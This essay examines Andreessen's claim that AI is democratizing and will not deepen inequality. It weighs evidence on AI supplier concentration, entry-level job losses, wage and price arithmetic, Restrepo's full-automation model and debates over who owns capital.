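In late 2025 Andreessen asked whether a few companies or governments would end up controlling everything through AI. He answered that AI was proving "hyperdemocratizing", since it already had about 600 million users. The journalist Robert Wright objected in Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* that people who worry about concentrated power already expect everyone to use AI. A company can influence a whole society through its chatbot only if many people rely on it.

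Wright's objection holds even if buyers keep 99.9999% of the value, because a company that gives its chatbot away still decides how it works. He gives the example of a company that leaves journals of a certain ideology out of its training data. A company could also have its chatbot steer people toward particular products without their noticing. Wright compares Andreessen to a student who reads George Orwell's *1984* and is pleased that everybody gets a free screen, though he admits that a chatbot is far more useful than a screen.

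Wright says that what matters is who controls AI, how many suppliers there are and how they are related. Andreessen could therefore answer that a company that slants its chatbot will lose users if they can easily switch. The users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had tried an average of 2.6 AI products, and the value they placed on AI didn't differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Avoiding regulation that shuts out competitors, as Andreessen advocates, would also help keep the market open to new suppliers.

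But switching protects people only from slants they notice. Also, 81% of those users had ChatGPT among their tools. The suppliers also have close ties. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft and Nvidia as investors in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon as investors in Anthropic. In November 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a major hub for open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

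Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme case in which a few companies supply much of the world's mental work and can punish a country by cutting off its access. He presents this as unlikely and says it depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the best models. Open-weight models offer some protection, because no company can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. A country that lost access to the best models could run an open-weight model instead, and the harm would depend on how far that model lagged behind them.

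## Whether access to AI protects people who lose income

Someone can have cheap and reliable access to AI and still become much poorer if AI does their job. Andreessen's two premises are about people as buyers, but most people need wages to buy things. His conclusion that AI will not deepen inequality therefore depends on what happens to their wages. He argues that work will not run out, and that if AI did crash wages, it would have to crash prices too.

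### Why Andreessen expects work to continue

In the essay a16z published, Andreessen blames the fear of mass unemployment on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so a job taken by a machine is gone for good. In his account, a firm that uses a machine can make the same goods with less labor, so the price falls and customers have money left over. They spend it on other things, and the firms that make those things hire the workers who lost their old jobs. He says wages rise too, because employers compete for workers and pay them according to their marginal productivity, which is what one more worker adds to output. Andreessen notes that people panicked about outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

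This is textbook economics, and it fits the past well. But Andreessen also relies on Milton Friedman's remark that "human wants and needs are endless". Endless wants mean there will always be more work to do, but people may not be the cheapest way to do it. Andreessen says that if AI takes the new jobs as well, the cycle repeats and wages grow even higher, but he doesn't explain who would pay those wages, or for what.

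The claim about wages has a similar gap. Suppose ten people move 1,000 boxes a day in a warehouse, and the owner adds robots that raise the total to 10,000. Average output per worker has gone up tenfold. But if the robots and nine people could move 9,990 boxes, the tenth person adds only 10 boxes a day, and the owner won't pay much for that. Machines have usually raised what an extra worker adds because they needed people to run them, but AI may not do the same.

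The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model how automation affects workers' pay by treating the economy as a list of tasks that either people or machines carry out. If people do 60 of 100 equally valuable tasks, workers receive 60% of all income. If machines then take over ten of those 60 tasks, workers' share falls to 50%. Their total pay falls too unless output rises by at least 20%, since half of 120 equals 60% of 100. Adding 25 new tasks for people would bring workers' share back to 60% (75 tasks out of 125).

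The lump of labor is a fallacy in this model too, and automation can raise wages, but it won't necessarily do so. Wages depend on how much machines lower the cost of production and how fast new work for people appears, and both are empirical questions.

### What has happened to jobs so far

AI can help less skilled workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and the least skilled improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely improved. Some agents got the assistant earlier than others, so the researchers could attribute the difference to AI with some confidence. But they measured productivity at only one company, and a company whose agents solve 14% more problems an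 hour could handle the same work with about 88 agents instead of 100.

Young workers have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mostly from less hiring rather than more departures. It appears in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

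Some of the same study's results favor Andreessen's argument. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay hasn't fallen in the way employment has.

The researchers call these findings descriptive, not causal. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT's release, it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that interest rates are a poor explanation for the drop in entry-level hiring. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and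 earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This is consistent with steady base pay, since graduates who take lower-paying jobs earn less even if no employer cuts salaries.

Other researchers have found almost no effect on workers' pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of both. They compared workers who used chatbots with workers who didn't, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This method is better suited to isolating the effect of AI than comparing occupations. But a study of employed people can easily miss those who weren't hired, and the data end in 2024.

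In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on AI and office careers. Irwin and Brown (2026) write in *1m+ missing jobs* that the report puts US white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 growth trend. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it barely changed elsewhere.

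The 1.5 million figure is the weakest of these results as evidence about AI, because it measures the distance from a trend line, and anything that slowed hiring could have contributed. The report itself mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The 4.4 million new jobs are roughly what Andreessen would predict, but the figure doesn't show whether the people shut out of office work got those jobs, or what the jobs paid.

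AI has not caused a general crash in wages so far, but it may have deprived some young people of their first office job. Access to AI is poor compensation for that loss. In the survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, the average American user valued chatbots at about $1,500 a year, which is 3% of a $50,000 salary.

### If wages crash, prices crash too

Andreessen makes his fallback argument in a social media post from early 2025, quoted by Landymore in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*. He wrote that if AI crashes wages, then "logically, necessarily" productivity also soars and prices fall to almost nothing. The result would be a "consumer cornucopia", with everything people need and want available for pennies. The headline is unfair to him, since the post describes what would follow from a wage crash and doesn't call for one.

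The post's argument has some logic, since employers would stop paying people well only if machines did the work for less, and competition would pass the saving on to customers. But wages are only part of what a product costs. If a carpenter's pay makes up $60 of the cost of a $100 chair and falls by 80%, the chair's price falls by only 48%, to $52, because the wood, energy and rent are no cheaper. Wages can also fall sharply in one occupation at a time, and a translator whose income collapses gains very little from cheap translation.

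In an example more favorable to Andreessen, some prices fall more than wages do. A worker earns $50,000 and spends 60% of it on goods that AI can make cheaply and 40% on housing and other scarce things. Then wages fall by 80%, AI-made goods become 90% cheaper, and the prices of scarce things stay the same. Another person, who started with the same income and bought the same things, owns shares in AI companies, and their income doubles.

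| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made goods in the basket | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Housing and other scarce things | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Whole basket | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Worker's income | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Owner's income | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Baskets the worker can buy | 1 | 0.43 |
| Baskets the owner can buy | 1 | 4.35 |

The worker can now afford less than half of what they used to buy, and the owner can afford more than four times as much. Even if AI-made goods were free, the basket would cost $20,000, twice the worker's income. The worker could spend $3,000 on the same AI-made goods as before and the other $7,000 on housing and the rest of the basket, but that $7,000 would buy only about a third of the housing and other items they used to have.

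Andreessen is right that falling prices can make up for a large pay cut. In general, a worker can still afford the old basket if

*w* ≥ *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*)

where *w* is the new wage as a fraction of the old one, *s* is the share of spending that goes on AI-made goods, and *p* is their new price as a fraction of the old one. Here the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.46, so wages could fall by 54% before the worker lost anything. But cheaper goods can't close the gap with the owner. Both pay the same prices, so if they buy the same basket, someone with ten times the income can always buy ten times as much.

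Andreessen could say that housing, education and health care are scarce only because regulation keeps AI out of them. If he is right, letting AI in would help a lot. Suppose $6,000 of the $20,000 pays for land and the other $14,000 pays for services such as building work, teaching and medical care. If AI cut the $14,000 by 90% as well, the whole basket would cost $10,400, and the worker could almost afford it.

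AI can't make more land in the places where people want to live. The owner now has ten times as much to spend on it as the worker. If owners bid the price up until the land costs $12,000, the basket costs $16,400 and the worker again can't afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on wealth after AI takes over all work, predicts that anything in fixed supply, including land on Earth, will soar in value if humanity keeps growing. Some evidence points the other way, though. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so much of what people pay for is the building and the closeness to other people. If jobs no longer tied anyone to an expensive city, workers could move somewhere cheaper.

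Lower incomes also weaken the first premise, that greed leads companies to sell to everyone. People with no income can't pay even pennies for a product. Companies might offer them a free version funded by advertising, but advertisers have little reason to pay for the attention of people with no money. Andreessen could reply that the cost of serving each person will fall too, so a tiny payment would be enough. A universal basic income would provide that payment, but he rejects the idea.

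### When computers can do all the work

Economists have also studied the extreme case that Andreessen's imagined reader raises, in which AI can do every job. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) makes two main assumptions: that computers can do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, as Andreessen does.

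Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, and "supplementary" tasks, perhaps including crafts and hospitality. Computers eventually take on all the bottleneck tasks. People can still work alongside them or do supplementary tasks, but they can't earn more than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If it takes $40,000 of computing a year to do an accountant's job, no employer will pay an accountant more than that. The economy keeps growing as people build more computers, but the accountant's pay stays the same.

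If *H* is the computing power it would take to do everything people do, and *Q* is the computing power available, the labor share can't exceed

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Workers get at most half of all income when *Q* equals *H*, and at most 1% when *Q* is 99 times *H*. In the long run, their share falls to zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

Replacing human workers with AI could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold just to match 8 billion people.

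Restrepo's most encouraging result for Andreessen is that workers as a group don't end up poorer. If total wages fell below their old level, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn what they used to earn. Since a competitive economy already uses everyone where they add the most, total wages must be at least that high. But people with particular skills can still lose a great deal, sometimes suddenly, because the result covers only total wages. It also assumes that computing and labor are the only scarce resources. If production needs land as well, people in the AI-free zone have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages and land income together would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but tenants who own no land would receive none of the land income.

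In the model with the most serious treatment of full automation, Andreessen is largely right about living standards, because workers keep their purchasing power, but wrong about inequality, because their share of income disappears.

Other economists dispute how far the labor share would fall. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that machines can never do at least one essential kind of physical work. In the simplest version, if physical work accounts for 30% of the value of output, workers keep 30% of income however powerful computers become. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be essential for checking AI's work, because unchecked work could do hidden damage to the economy. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages can collapse but later grow faster and faster if AI speeds up research enough. Even then,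 the labor share declines, and limited resources such as land would probably slow the recovery in wages.

### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to owners, inequality depends on who the owners are. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that in the past the accumulation of wealth corrected itself. As the rich bought more equipment, each piece earned less and workers became more valuable, because a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. Once robots can use the hammers, they argue, the rich can keep adding machines without needing more workers, so this correction stops.

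Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's capital earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But returns would differ. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually their own home, and a cheap house earns nothing extra from automation. Company shares would gain much more, and they are owned more unequally than wealth as a whole, with a Gini coefficient over 0.9.

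From there, Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that ordinary people can't buy into. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, which is a problem for Andreessen's argument because it covers all 8 billion people on Earth. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing machines that made their workers more productive, but that won't help much if machines don't need workers.

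Wider ownership would solve much of the problem. The worker in the basket example is $13,000 a year short of the old standard of living. At a 5% return, $260,000 of shares would make up the difference. If automation raised returns to 50%, $26,000 would be enough. But 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that Trammell and Patel jump from a rising capital share to one of 100%. For capital to grow without limit, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward people for saving, however many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year. Once returns fall below that, capital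 stops growing, perhaps with owners receiving 60% or 70% of income.

This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but it doesn't show that AI will not deepen inequality. Suppose output triples from $100 to $300 while the capital share rises from 30% to 70%. Workers' income goes from $70 to $90, and owners' income goes from $30 to $210. Everyone is richer and labor still matters, but owners now receive more than twice as much as workers. Albrecht finds it plausible that the capital share will rise for some time. He also uses that share as a stand-in for inequality, which he admits is a big assumption. This leaves out how unequally people own capital.

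Albrecht disagrees more sharply with Trammell and Patel about the remedy. They want a steep global tax on capital. Albrecht argues that people would then save less, so firms would have fewer machines and workers would earn lower wages, for as long as workers still matter to production. Even a worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people can avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it. A tax on land avoids the problem, since nobody can move land abroad or reduce the supply of it. But Trammell and Patel point out that such a tax can't raise more than land and other natural resources earn, which is only about 5% of world income.
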